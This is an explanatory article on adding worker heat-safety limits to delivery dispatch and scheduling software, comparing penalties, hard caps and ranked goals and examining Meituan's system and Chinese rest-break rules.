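# Building worker safety limits into automated dispatch and scheduling systems

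## How dispatch software chooses, and where a safety limit can enter

Automated dispatch and scheduling systems are programs that decide which worker does which job, and when. A dispatch system assigns orders, loads or trips to workers as they arise. When a restaurant order comes in at 12:40, the program picks someone to offer it to within seconds. A scheduling system fixes in advance who works when, as with a shop's rota for next week or an airline's crew plan for next month. Food delivery needs both. Reyes, Erera and colleagues (2018), in *The Meal Delivery Routing Problem*, split the work into assigning couriers to orders during the day and planning couriers' shifts beforehand, and they wrote algorithms for each. (A courier, here, is anyone who delivers food or parcels by bicycle, scooter or motorcycle, whatever their legal status.)

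Companies adopted dispatch software to save time and money, and it takes workers' health into account only if someone programs it to. There are several ways to do that, and they differ greatly in how well they protect workers when conditions are dangerous. The differences are clearest in extreme heat, because that is when a platform (a company that assigns work to couriers or drivers through an app) has the most to gain from sending people out. Couriers are busiest around midday, and a hot day can bring a rush of orders.

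### What the software computes

Every dispatch program starts with candidates, the possible pairings of workers and jobs. *LLM-DR* (2026), a research simulation of a delivery platform, uses a typical procedure. Every ten minutes, the simulated dispatcher gathers new orders and those still waiting from the previous half hour, finds idle riders within two kilometres, and offers each order to at most three of them. Orders that nobody takes wait for a later round.

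The program then has to estimate the outcome of each pairing. DoorDash, an American delivery platform, describes its dispatch engine as two layers. Machine-learning models first predict how an order would unfold if a particular courier took it. Those predictions then go into a mixed-integer optimisation model, which handles problems where some decisions can't be fractional, such as whether a courier takes an order.

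The solver needs an objective, a single number such as profit or on-time deliveries that the software maximizes or minimizes. It also needs constraints. A hard constraint is a condition that every assignment must meet, even if meeting it worsens the objective. *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider-Order Assignment* (2026) uses a compact set: each order goes to exactly one rider, no rider carries more than a fixed number of orders or more than a fixed total size, the pickup is nearby, and the food arrives within the promised time. The model also includes a penalty, an amount that worsens the objective when an assignment causes some harm, but that a large enough gain can outweigh. Here it applies to plans that load some riders much more heavily than others.

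Some systems assign orders one at a time instead of solving the whole problem at once. The method in *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the most urgent order and scores each courier by how much the order would add to the cost of that courier's route. After assigning the orders, it tries a limited number of changes to the plan to lower the total cost. If no courier can feasibly take an order, the order waits for the next round.

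Designers can easily leave worker safety out of such a model without deciding to. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes a model that covers nearly half a million combinations of area and time. For each one, it chooses a level of peak pay (extra money that draws couriers out) and a batch rate (the share of deliveries combined with others in one trip). It minimises delivery time under two hard constraints, a total budget and a requirement to choose exactly one pay level and one batch rate for each combination. Neither constraint concerns couriers' health, so the model does not limit how long a courier spends in the sun.

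### Heat as a number

A heat limit must be based on a quantity that software can compute. Air temperature is a poor choice because of how the body sheds heat.

In most jobs, muscles turn 12 to 18% of the energy they use into work, according to *Climate change and workplace heat stress*, 2025 guidance from the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The rest becomes heat, which the body sheds by sending blood to the skin and by sweating. When the surroundings are warmer than the skin, the body gains heat from them and has to cool itself almost entirely by evaporating sweat. If humid air slows that evaporation, core temperature climbs from its normal resting range of 36.5 to 37.5 °C. Muscles and skin compete for blood, the heart works harder, and sweating drains fluid and salts. This can lead to heat exhaustion or heat stroke, which can kill. Milder strain also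 dulls alertness and judgement, which is dangerous for someone riding a scooter through traffic.

The guidance keeps WHO's 1969 limit, under which core temperature should not exceed 38 °C over an eight-hour shift. The limit is deliberately cautious. When a group of workers averages 38 °C, the chance that a given worker has reached 39.2 °C is below one in 10,000.

Nobody can take couriers' core temperature all day, so most occupational rules use an index of the surroundings instead. The commonest is wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT), which the American military developed in the 1950s to reduce heat illness among troops in training. Outdoors in the sun the formula is:

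WBGT = 0.7 × natural wet-bulb temperature + 0.2 × globe temperature + 0.1 × air temperature

The natural wet-bulb reading comes from a thermometer in a wet wick exposed to moving air and sun, so it reflects humidity and wind. The globe reading comes from a thermometer inside a black sphere that absorbs radiant heat. Air temperature has a tenth of the weight.

On a hypothetical humid day, the air is at 32 °C, the wet bulb reads 27 °C and the globe reads 45 °C, which gives a wet bulb globe temperature (WBGT) of 31.1 °C. On a hypothetical dry day, the air is at 36 °C, the wet bulb reads 20 °C and the globe reads 50 °C, which gives a WBGT of 27.6 °C. A rule that suspends work at an air temperature of 35 °C would stop couriers on the dry day but let them work on the humid one, the more dangerous day.

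Weather station readings can misrepresent riders' heat exposure in other ways too. *Climate-Related Heat Stress and Psychological Outcomes in Self-Employed Delivery Workers*, a study of couriers in Brasília, used a station with a mean reading of 23.25 °C. The paper argues that this mild figure probably understates the strain, since riders work in direct sun above asphalt that may reach 50 to 60 °C, next to hot engines and often in synthetic jackets. Heat exposure also varies from street to street with shade. *Heat exposure and coping strategies for food delivery riders* (2024) modelled a commercial district of Nanjing and found that shade from buildings and trees lowered mean radiant temperature, a measure of the heat arriving from the sun and surrounding surfaces, by 10.6 to 21.1 °C on average.

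A safe WBGT also depends on how hard the person is working. The international standard, ISO 7243, puts the ceiling for continuous work at 30 °C for light effort, 28 °C for moderate, 26 °C for heavy and 25 °C for very heavy. These figures are for people used to the heat; newcomers need lower ones. For heavy work, the official ceilings that WHO and WMO list range from 25 °C in Cyprus to 29.4 °C in NATO's guidance. Whoever sets a threshold, the value at which a rule starts to apply, is therefore partly deciding how much risk to accept.

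### The same afternoon under a penalty and under a cap

Suppose that each order keeps a courier in the heat for 20 minutes and earns the platform 4 euros. An engineer adds a penalty of 0.25 euros for each minute of exposure. The order now carries a charge of 5 euros against a gain of 4, so the software turns it down. (The charge exists only inside the calculation. The courier never sees the money.)

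Then, on a hot afternoon, a surge in demand raises the gain to 7 euros an order while the penalty stays at 5. Each order still gains 2 euros after the penalty, so the software keeps assigning them until the courier has delivered six orders in two hours and spent the whole time in the heat. The rule hasn't changed, but it no longer protects the courier because orders have become more valuable, and this happens on the day the courier needs protection most.

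If a hard constraint of 60 minutes' exposure per courier replaces the penalty in the two-hour afternoon, the courier can take only three of the six orders, whatever they are worth. Giving up the other three costs the platform 21 euros per courier, or 0.35 euros for each of the 60 minutes of riding that the cap rules out. Economists call the amount the objective would gain if a constraint were loosened by one unit its shadow price. Here one extra minute would gain nothing, because an order needs 20, so the 0.35 is the gain from a whole extra order divided by its minutes. On an ordinary day, with orders worth 4 euros, the same cap has a shadow price of 0.20 euros a minute. The engineer's penalty of 0.25 happened to lie between the two.

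The penalty's effect depends on which minutes it applies to. The engineer penalized every minute, but the penalty could apply only to minutes beyond 60.

| Rule | Ordinary day, 4 euros an order | Surge day, 7 euros an order |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 orders | 6 orders |
| 0.25 euros on every minute | 0 orders | 6 orders |
| 0.25 euros on each minute beyond 60 | 3 orders | 6 orders |
| 0.40 euros on each minute beyond 60 | 3 orders | 3 orders |
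| Cap of 60 minutes | 3 orders | 3 orders |

The charge on every minute never leaves the courier with exactly three orders on either day, because when all orders are alike, either all of them are worth taking or none is. If the six orders were worth 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4 euros, any rate between 0.30 and 0.40 euros a minute would stop the courier after three, but the next day's orders would need a new rate.

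The charge on the excess does match the cap once its rate is high enough, and this is a general result. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) sets it out for a broad class of optimisation problems: a charge on the amount by which a plan breaks its constraints leads to the same solution as the constraints themselves, provided the rate exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is the mathematical name for a shadow price. For the courier, the software would maximise

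platform's gain − rate × max(0, minutes in the heat − 60)

and the rate would have to exceed 0.35 euros on the surge day.

The highest shadow price changes with demand. If a football final raises the gain to 12 euros an order, the rate must exceed 0.60 euros a minute. It must be higher still when only part of an order falls outside the cap. If a courier has already ridden 45 minutes on the 7-euro afternoon, another 20-minute order breaks the cap by only 5 minutes and still earns 7 euros, so a rate below 1.40 euros a minute won't stop it. A platform can set the rate so high that no plausible gain will exceed it, but the rate then works as a cap. With a lower rate, the limit fails when demand peaks. Engineers who design controllers for industrial plant know this problem. Wills and Heath, in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, note that if the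 penalty term is not large enough, the guarantee that constraints will hold whenever possible may be lost.

Weakening a penalty is also harder to notice than raising a cap. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements when training neural networks, and much of its argument applies to dispatch. A penalty rate sets only a trade-off, and the level of exposure is a by-product. Anyone can check whether a courier rode more than 60 minutes, and raising the cap to 80 is a visible change that a union or an inspector can contest. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 0.40 to 0.30 also relaxes protection, but it can pass for routine tuning.

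They also describe a middle course, in which the software keeps adjusting the penalty rate, raising it while the limit is being exceeded and lowering it when there is slack. On a test task with a required level of 70%, none of 20 fixed rates hit the target, while the self-adjusting version hit it in 15 of the 20 settings tried. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed rate that worked. A dispatch system built this way would raise the penalty on a courier's minutes as a surge developed. If it adjusted the rate between rounds, though, the rate would rise only after some couriers had gone over the limit.

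### Putting safety first in a ranking

A third method uses no rates. The software takes its goals in order of priority. It finds the best attainable value for the first goal, then optimises the second using only the plans that achieve that value, and so on down the list. This is called lexicographic optimisation, after the way a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second.

Kieu, Do and To (2026), in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*, compared ranked goals with a weighted score on 48 synthetic problems in which a provider assigns caregivers to home visits. The weighted score rewarded a good match between caregiver and visit and penalized overtime and sending a patient several different caregivers. The ranking put few caregivers per patient first, low overtime second and good matches last. Compared with the score, it improved both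 of the top two goals in 42 problems and worsened neither in any, but matches were poorer in all 48, by a median of 6.3%. With both penalties at four times their published weight, the score reproduced the ranking's result in 8 problems, and at eight times in 25. None of the weights they tried did so in all 48. Overtime is only a loose stand-in for a worker's health, but the weighted score failed in a similar way to the courier's, because a penalty rate that gives the right answer on one set of data can give the wrong one on another.

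If a delivery platform's top goal were to minimize minutes in the heat, the best plan would be to deliver nothing. Kieu and colleagues avoid this because a hard constraint in their model requires every visit to take place. A platform that may decline orders would do better to minimize minutes beyond the cap first, and then maximize profit.

*A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) includes both standard ways of ranking goals. The first multiplies the top goal by a very large weight and solves a single problem. The second solves for the top goal alone, turns the result into a constraint, and solves again for the second goal. The large weight is another penalty, and it works only if it outweighs everything the lower goal could gain. Solving in stages avoids having to guess how large that weight should be.

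A fourth possibility is to swap the objective and the constraint. In *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, Weng and Yu (2021) minimise riders' waiting time while guaranteeing customers a decent service. They argue that dispatch designed without regard to labour rights wastes riders' time and leads them to drive dangerously.

In practice, most rules apply only some of the time. A welfare override is a worker-protection rule that takes precedence over the software's objective when a stated condition is met. An example is "Once WBGT reaches 28 °C, no courier rides more than 60 minutes in any two hours." Below that temperature, the software optimizes its objective as usual. The most drastic form is a heat stop, which suspends all deliveries.

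The 60 minutes in that rule fit WHO and WMO guidance, which recommends averaging effort over one to two hours. If riding takes 300 watts, the guidance's reference figure for moderate work, and resting takes 115, an hour of each averages about 208 watts. That is much closer to light work (180 watts) than to moderate work, and the ISO ceiling for light work is 2 °C higher. Resting for half the time can therefore raise the WBGT limit by up to about 2 °C. Some studies have questioned whether such averages are a sound basis for work and rest cycles, so a careful rule would leave a margin.

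### Levers outside the assignment step

So far the orders, the distances and the number of couriers have all been fixed, and a platform controls every one of them.

The platform can refuse orders, stop accepting them for a while, or shrink the delivery area. If the average trip falls from 20 minutes to 15, a 60-minute cap allows four orders instead of three, and the platform recovers 7 of the 21 euros it lost on the surge day. Auad, Erera and Savelsbergh (2022) built an algorithm that resizes couriers' working regions and assigns their deliveries at the same time. In their experiments, delivery times were comparable to those with one large region, and couriers were as satisfied as with small fixed regions. They did not design the algorithm for heat, but it would work for that too.

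Longer deadlines let a courier carry several orders in one trip, which cuts duplicate travel. Feng and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between couriers' cost and customers' waiting time. In hot weather, making customers wait longer also reduces couriers' time in the sun.

Higher peak pay can bring out more couriers. If it doubles the number on the street, each of them can stay within three orders and all six still arrive. Total exposure doesn't fall, because the same riding time is spread over more people, and the bonus draws out some who might have stayed at home in the heat. *Balancing service quality and riders' welfare in on-demand delivery order dispatching* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses money differently. Riders can hand back a delayed order, and the platform offers others an incentive to take it. In numerical experiments based on a new town in Shanghai, generous payments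 lowered total operating costs.

Routes also affect riders' heat stress. The Nanjing study estimated that more shade, more north–south streets and alternative routes could reduce momentary heat stress by 15.5% and cumulative heat stress by 13.2%.

A scheduling system can act earlier, by placing shifts away from the hottest hours. Such rules also reduce how well the plan can perform. *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024) proposes measuring this loss by comparing the actual plan with the best result attainable with the same total working time but no shift rules. The gap shows the combined effect of all the constraints, whereas a shadow price gives the effect of tightening one of them slightly.

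### The case for penalties, and where caps go wrong

The best argument for a penalty is that heat risk rises gradually. *A nationwide analysis of heat and workplace injuries in the United States* (Alahmad, Kessler and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 injuries that larger American workplaces had reported to the federal safety regulator. For each injury, it compared the heat index, which combines air temperature and humidity, on that day with the heat index on other days for the same worker. The odds of injury began to climb at a heat index of about 85 °F (29 °C) and rose faster above 90 °F (32 °C). Compared with a day at 80 °F, they were 3% higher at or above 90 °F, 10% higher at or above 100 °F and 20% higher at or above 110 °F. These results don't justify treating 89 °F as safe and 91 °F as forbidden. A penalty that grows with the heat can follow the rise in risk, and it also discourages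 exposure below any threshold, where a cap does nothing.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better tool when a quantity has no clear threshold, or when the aim is to discourage something rather than forbid it. Penalties and limits are also easy to combine. A penalty that rises with every minute can handle the graded risk, while a cap sets the level that nobody should ever exceed. Kieu and colleagues already do this by fixing a maximum workload for each caregiver and discouraging overtime below that maximum.

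A courier may reach a 60-minute cap while still carrying an order, and stopping abruptly would leave them standing in the sun. The software therefore has to apply the cap when it offers an order, by checking whether the whole trip will fit. Because this check uses predicted minutes, a real limit of 60 requires a planning limit of 55 or less if trips often run five minutes over.

Then there may be no feasible assignment. Ten couriers capped at three orders each can carry only 30 of the afternoon's 60. A model that requires every order to go to exactly one rider, as the one in *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider-Order Assignment* does, then has no solution, and the program either fails or uses whatever fallback its programmers provided. Process engineers have worked on this problem for decades. In *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*,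 Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) sort a plant controller's limits into those that can never be broken, such as physical limits, those that can be broken only when the limits cannot all be met, and soft limits that carry a penalty. When the limits conflict, their method breaks the ones that may be broken as little as possible, in strict order of priority. They warn that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to choose ordinary penalty weights that respect such an order in every situation.

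When a delivery platform's dispatch software cannot meet every constraint, it should relax the promised delivery time first and the heat cap last, if at all. If nobody specifies that order, the software may relax the heat cap first.

Urgent medicine is a hard case because a cap that blocks a burger delivery at minute 61 also blocks an insulin delivery. A penalty can let the insulin through if its delivery is given a very high value, but the platform can give the same value to anything else it chooses to mark as urgent. A cap needs a separate rule for exceptions that states which goods qualify, who confirms this, and how much rest the courier gets afterwards. Sending an air-conditioned van may be better than either approach.

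Measurement error is the last difficulty, and it affects a cap more than a penalty. An error of one degree changes a graded penalty only slightly, but near a cap's threshold it can reverse the decision. A 5 °C error in the globe reading changes WBGT by one degree, and *Wet Bulb Globe Temperature* notes that globe and wet-bulb observations are often sparse, so most users have to estimate them from ordinary weather data. WBGT also overestimates how well sweat evaporates in humid, still air. A fixed time limit is imprecise too. In the experiment behind *Stress Response and Safe Driving Time of Bus Drivers in Hot Weather*, drivers' body temperature stayed stable in 32 and 36 °C conditions, but in 40 °C conditions it reached the safe limit after an average of 53 minutes. For those drivers, a 60-minute cap would be needlessly strict at 36 °C and too loose at 40 °C.

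The usual remedy is to set the threshold low. The limits that WHO and WMO review are meant to protect people in more than 95% of exposures, so they also stop work on many occasions when most workers would have been fine. According to the guidance, false alarms just above the limit can erode the trust of supervisors and workers.

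## Meituan's dispatch system: several goals combined in one score

Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform in China, has published an unusually full account of its dispatch system. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes software that handles more than 60 million orders a day for over five million active couriers. Most of the researchers work for Meituan, so this is the company's own version, and it describes the system as it stood when the paper appeared. It is detailed enough to show which interests the calculation includes and which it leaves out.

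### From order to courier in 30 seconds

The software runs every 30 seconds for a whole city at once. Each run collects the new orders and the couriers' positions, and must finish within 10 seconds because couriers keep moving and outdated positions would lead to poor assignments.

The first stage predicts the route each available courier would ride if given the order. The program inserts pickups and drop-offs one at a time, then tries moving late stops forward and early stops back. Two hard constraints are that the courier must collect each meal before delivering it and must never carry more than their capacity. Before noon on a typical day, the program works out more than 48 million of these routes a minute. Couriers often ignore the theoretically best route, so the engineers trained the route model on real trips. The model scores each route on distance, duration, complexity and the courier's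 preferences.

In the second stage, the program scores each pairing of courier and order on several goals. A time score measures how late the food would be, and a distance score measures how much further the courier would travel. The program multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. In a hypothetical order with two candidates, courier A would deliver 4 minutes late and ride an extra 0.5 km, while courier B would be on time but ride an extra 1.5 km. With a weight of 1 per minute late and 2 per extra kilometre, A scores 5 and B scores 3, and the lower score wins. If the weight on lateness drops to 0.4, A scores 2.6 and gets the order.

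In the third stage, the program looks for the set of assignments with the best total score across the city. At the lunch peak a courier may carry five orders, so there are far too many possible combinations to check them all. The program therefore assigns the orders in several passes, guided by models trained on high-quality solutions and on how experienced couriers group their deliveries.

### Weights that follow the shortfall

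Everything depends on the weights, and a fixed set would not work all day, because couriers carry many more orders at noon than at three in the afternoon. Meituan's engineers give each goal a target for each city and period of the day. They start from the average that past dispatch decisions achieved and add an offset, which managers can raise for a goal they care about more. After every run the program updates each weight:

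new weight = g × (shortfall against the target, or zero if there is none) + (1 − g) × old weight

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weight reacts. Suppose g is 0.2, the weight on punctuality is 0.10, and punctuality falls 0.30 short of its target. The new weight is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14. If the shortfall persists, the weight rises to 0.17, then 0.20, and gradually approaches 0.30. Once punctuality meets its target, the weight shrinks by a fifth at each run, and after five minutes about a tenth is left.

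The weight can never exceed the largest recent shortfall, so a goal can stay below its target indefinitely if the other goals outweigh it. This makes Meituan's rule weaker than Ramirez and colleagues' self-adjusting penalty. The rule is reasonable for balancing punctuality against distance but would be a poor way to enforce a safety limit.

DoorDash goes further by using a learned policy to adjust the weights. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes a deployed system in which the policy uses local conditions to choose a multiplier that shifts the balance between fast delivery and combining orders. The policy controls only this multiplier, and a separate optimiser still decides which assignments are feasible. A heat cap in that optimiser would therefore apply whatever multiplier the policy chose, but the influence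 of a heat penalty in the objective would vary with the multiplier.

### Caution about late food

Meituan's software also has a setting for caution. Nobody knows exactly when a restaurant will finish a meal, so the program samples many possible preparation times, works out how late the courier's orders would be in each case, and computes two figures. One is the average over all the samples. The other is the average over the worst of them, a measure that statisticians call conditional value-at-risk. The score blends the two:

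score = (1 − a) × average case + a × worst cases

Suppose that courier A would be 2 minutes late on average but 20 minutes late in the worst tenth of cases, while courier B would be 4 minutes late on average and 8 in the worst tenth. With a at 0.1, A scores 3.8 and B scores 4.4, so A gets the order. With a at 0.5, A scores 11 and B scores 6, so B gets it.

Every half hour the program picks a new value of a, using a statistical model of how each value is likely to affect results such as the on-time rate and the distance travelled. Liang and colleagues write that the system tends to be more averse to risk at the lunch peak and in extreme weather. The risk here is late food rather than harm to couriers, so in a heatwave the system gives more weight to avoiding long waits for customers. Couriers may benefit by accident, since someone who already carries four meals could run very late and becomes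 less likely to get a fifth, but that order then goes to another courier riding in the same heat.

### What the live tests measured

Meituan tested both mechanisms in live comparisons, each lasting at least two weeks per city. In nine cities, the adjustable caution setting raised the on-time rate by 0.27 percentage points and cut the average travel distance by 1.20%. In five cities, the adaptive weights raised the on-time rate by 0.33 points and cut distance by 0.92%.

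These gains are small per order. If the effect held nationwide, 0.27 points across 60 million daily orders would mean about 160,000 more punctual deliveries a day. For the individual courier, 1.2% of the average 1.5 km trip is 18 metres. Liang and colleagues give no margins of error and do not report effects on injuries, hours or illness.

Their larger figures compare 2022 with 2019, the year Meituan introduced the system. The average delivery became 21% faster, couriers travelled 24% less per order, and the number of orders a full-time courier delivered in a day rose by almost 110%. If the changes in distance and order numbers applied to the same couriers, each of them would have travelled about 60% farther a day. The software didn't cause all of the increase, because daily orders doubled in the peak season while the number of couriers grew by only a third. Shorter trips per order don't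 reduce a courier's exposure to heat if the courier fills the time saved with more orders.

Mao, Tian and Liu (2025), in *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China*, surveyed 1,092 couriers in Beijing, Shanghai and Jinan and found that those with more orders or longer hours were more likely to report an illness they attributed to the job. The couriers averaged 39 orders and about 10 hours a day, and sunstroke was their third most common complaint. They reported both their workload and their illnesses at a single point in time, so the survey can't establish that heavier workloads caused the illnesses.

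### No goal or constraint for hours, rest or heat

The formal assignment problem in the appendix to Liang and colleagues' paper has one hard constraint, that each order goes to exactly one courier. The route stage adds the two constraints on pickups and capacity. Other rules, such as offering an order only to couriers near the restaurant, are there to reduce computation. No goal or constraint in the paper concerns how long a courier has worked, when they last rested or how hot it is.

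Safety limits could be added to the existing system. Daily hour limits and required breaks would be the easiest, because each run begins with a list of available couriers. If the program leaves out anyone who has reached the hour limit or is due a break, it cannot assign them an order in that run, however well they would score.

A heat limit has to be checked for each pairing of courier and order, since a courier with 15 minutes left under the cap could still take a short trip. The route stage already predicts how long each trip will take, and the sampling method already produces worst cases. Suppose the cap is 60 minutes in the heat, a courier has used 44, and a new order would take 12 minutes on average but 18 in the worst tenth of cases. The courier would finish under the cap at 56 minutes on average but would reach 62 in the worst cases, so the program should look for someone else. Meituan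 would also have to drop the rule that every order goes to a courier in the same run.

Engineers might prefer to add exposure as one more goal with its own adaptive weight, since the machinery is there. It would serve couriers badly:

- The target would start from past averages. If couriers spent most of every July afternoon in the sun, the software would treat that as normal unless a manager added a large offset.
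- The program compares totals or averages for a city with the target. One courier could ride for 100 minutes and another for 20, and the average would look acceptable.
- The weight would fade within minutes on a mild morning and would have to build up again after the heat had arrived.

When a restaurant runs late or a courier asks for help, Meituan's software can offer an uncollected order to another courier, provided the couriers involved agree. The software reassigned about 1% of all orders this way in June 2022. The same procedure could relieve a courier who is nearing a heat cap in the middle of a shift by reassigning their uncollected orders.

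Meituan also changed its goals during the Covid-19 pandemic, when orders surged in locked-down cities and couriers became scarce. It tolerated late deliveries and set its software to maximize completed orders instead of on-time deliveries. A welfare override for heat could relax deadlines in the same way. It would also need a cap, because a system that aims to complete as many orders as possible will keep couriers outdoors for as long as orders come in.

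### What has changed since

The main addition is a limit on hours. In September 2024 a 55-year-old courier collapsed and died in Hangzhou, and the public outcry led Meituan and its rival Ele.me to announce compulsory breaks that December, according to Caixin's *China’s Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders* (2024). The app now reminds couriers to rest after 8 hours with orders in hand and logs them off after 12, according to 云飞 (2026), *美团推进算法治理优化*, a Chinese news report on Meituan's own update. Yicai Global's *Chinese Takeout Sites Meituan, Ele.me Step Up Efforts* describes a log-off that lasts until the next day, and quotes a courier who worries that forced breaks may cut earnings.

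The log-off is a hard constraint, but its 12-hour threshold is high. The couriers in Mao and colleagues' survey averaged about 10 hours in total, and Meituan counts only the time they have an order. The threshold is the same at 20 °C and 40 °C, so a courier who starts at ten in the morning can work through an entire dangerous afternoon without coming near it.

China's market regulator has since recommended stricter limits in a voluntary national standard of December 2025. 观察者网's *安徽合肥：外卖员连续送单超4小时，20分钟内将不再派单* (2026), a report on new rules in the city of Hefei, says that under the standard a platform should warn couriers after four hours of continuous work and, in principle, send them no orders for 20 minutes. The working day should in principle not exceed 8 hours, while Meituan's app only shows a reminder at that point. Hefei's trial guidelines repeat the 20-minute pause without the words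 "in principle".

Platforms have also lengthened deadlines in bad weather, and Meituan has replaced fines for lateness with a points system, but neither change limits couriers' exposure. Another part of the software may even discourage rest. Mao and colleagues report that platforms record each order a freelance courier refuses and send fewer orders to those who refuse often. A courier who turns down midday trips to get out of the sun could therefore earn less in the evening too.

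Outsiders still find it hard to learn the weights. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) cites a Meituan researcher who counts 11 rounds of disclosure in which the company explained to couriers how it assigns orders and sets prices. The business-press report *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (陆 and 陈, 2026) records that by November 2026 Meituan was one of 18 platforms that had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms. The platforms published rules on dispatch and pay, but a courier can't learn from written rules what offset a manager has put on punctuality that day.

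Regulators face the same difficulty. In 央视新闻's *从比速度转向比质量 外卖平台如何破解“内卷式”竞争* (2026), a Chinese state television report, an official at Beijing's market regulator says that platforms treat their core algorithms as trade secrets and that the code is vast and takes a long time to understand. The official adds that the law does not define whether 25, 30 or 40 minutes is a proper delivery time. An inspector checking whether Meituan had tightened a weight would face all three problems.

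### Making the courier's time the objective

Weng and Yu swap the objective and the constraint, and calculate how much couriers must wait for the platform to keep a promise to customers. In their model, a single restaurant cooks one order at a time, and orders arrive at random. The platform chooses how fast to send couriers and how many may wait at the restaurant at once. Each courier takes one meal and leaves.

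Two formulas describe the result when the restaurant shares no information. Let r be the rate at which orders arrive divided by the rate at which the platform sends couriers, and let d be the largest number of couriers allowed to wait. With the average gap between orders as the unit of time:

customers' extra wait = r^(d+1) / (1 − r)

couriers' average wait = d − (r − r^(d+1)) / (1 − r)

With more couriers on standby, food leaves sooner but couriers are idle longer. The best policy keeps d as small as the promise to customers permits, then slows the flow of couriers until customers wait the full time it allows.

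Reducing customers' delay can make couriers wait much longer. Suppose an order comes in every two minutes and the platform can send at most 1.5 couriers per order. If customers will accept only 12 seconds of extra delay on average, up to eight couriers have to queue, and each waits about 12 minutes. If customers will accept two minutes, a queue of two is enough, and couriers wait 1.7 minutes on average. Weng and Yu prove that for demanding customers and a given supply of couriers, the two waits cannot both be close to zero.

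Some of the waiting is unnecessary, though. In their simulations, policies that kept the same promise to customers differed by up to a factor of four in how long couriers waited. When the restaurant tells the platform how many finished meals are on the counter, customers wait less and couriers wait no longer than before. According to recent Meituan figures reported by 云飞, waiting per order also fell by 18% in a year at pilot restaurants, where Meituan gave out a free meal-preparation tool and adjusted its dispatch rules.

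The model leaves out most of what makes delivery dangerous. Its couriers reach the restaurant as soon as the platform summons them, so it excludes riding, traffic, fatigue and weather. It also uses only averages. Its objective could be wrong on a hot day, because the minutes a courier spends waiting in an air-conditioned restaurant may be the only rest they get. Weng and Yu reason that a courier who waits less at the counter has more time to ride safely. That holds if the deadline stays the same and the platform doesn't fill the saved minutes with another order.

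Even with the roles reversed, the promise to customers is the constraint. If demand surges, the platform must keep average delay within the limit, even if couriers have to wait much longer. Protecting couriers in heat would require capping each courier's exposure and minimising customers' delay within that cap.

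## Longer deadlines and heat bonuses for food couriers

Chinese platforms and regulators have mostly not capped couriers' exposure to heat. Deliveries continue on hot days, but couriers get more time per order in bad weather, some get extra pay, and the app makes them stop after very long hours. The rise in orders on hot days, when customers least want to go out themselves, works against these measures.

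### How heat moves demand

The broadest evidence comes from *Urban food delivery services as extreme heat adaptation*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They used one large Chinese platform's records from 100 cities, which account for 78.5% of its orders in mainland China. The records cover 2017 to 2019 and January to August 2023, leaving out the pandemic years because lockdowns disrupted deliveries. The researchers compared each city's orders on days with different maximum temperatures, adjusting for rain, humidity, wind and anything that affected every city on the same date, such as a national holiday. The increases below are relative to a day with a maximum of 19 to 20 °C.

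| Daily maximum | All orders | Lunchtime orders | Orders per courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | +7.2% | +12.6% | +7.3% |
| 40 °C | +14.8% | +21.4% | +18.0% |

Dinner orders rose by only 5.0% at 40 °C, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can cook at home in the evening, whereas office workers at midday mostly choose between going out and ordering in. The extra orders therefore arrive between 10:30 and 13:30, as the day heats up.

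The extra orders also go to couriers who are already working. At 35 °C, orders per courier rose by almost exactly as much as total orders, which means few extra couriers can have come out to work. At 40 °C, orders per courier rose slightly more than total orders. Some couriers may have stayed at home, but the margins of error are too wide to tell.

The study also estimates how much heat exposure passes from customers to couriers. It scores exposure by multiplying an activity's effort by its duration and by the number of degrees the heat index exceeds 27 °C. Walking takes about 3.5 times as much energy as resting, so ten minutes on foot at a heat index of 37 °C scores roughly 3.5 × 10 × 10 = 350. On average, the courier takes on 45.8% of the exposure that the customer avoids by ordering in. The courier's exposure is lower, Zhang and colleagues explain, because the customer would have made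 a round trip, while the courier rides one way from the restaurant, often with several orders at once. Each courier's exposure over a year equals about 160 hours of riding at 35 °C, with more than half of it in July and August.

The 45.8% depends on the assumption that every customer would otherwise have travelled to the restaurant and back. Someone who would have eaten in the canteen downstairs avoids no heat by ordering, so all of the courier's exposure on that order is additional. The one-way explanation also leaves out the ride to the restaurant. For both reasons, the true share could well be higher. Another weakness, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used the day's maximum temperature for lunchtime orders. That overstates the heat for both couriers and customers, so it should distort the totals more than the share.

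Lu, Ge and Mao (2024), in *When Gig Work Meets Extreme Weather*, studied what couriers earn from the extra work. They analysed more than 580,000 orders and 1,272 couriers on a Chinese platform in Shanghai and Hangzhou in the summer of 2015. They chose 2015 because platforms then delivered little except food, which made the effect of heat easier to isolate. In July and August, each additional 5 °C brought 36 more orders an hour in each city, a rise of 9.6%. Using newer national data, Zhang and colleagues estimate a similar effect, with a rise in the maximum temperature from 30 to 35 °C adding 3.7 million lunchtime orders a day, or about a tenth.

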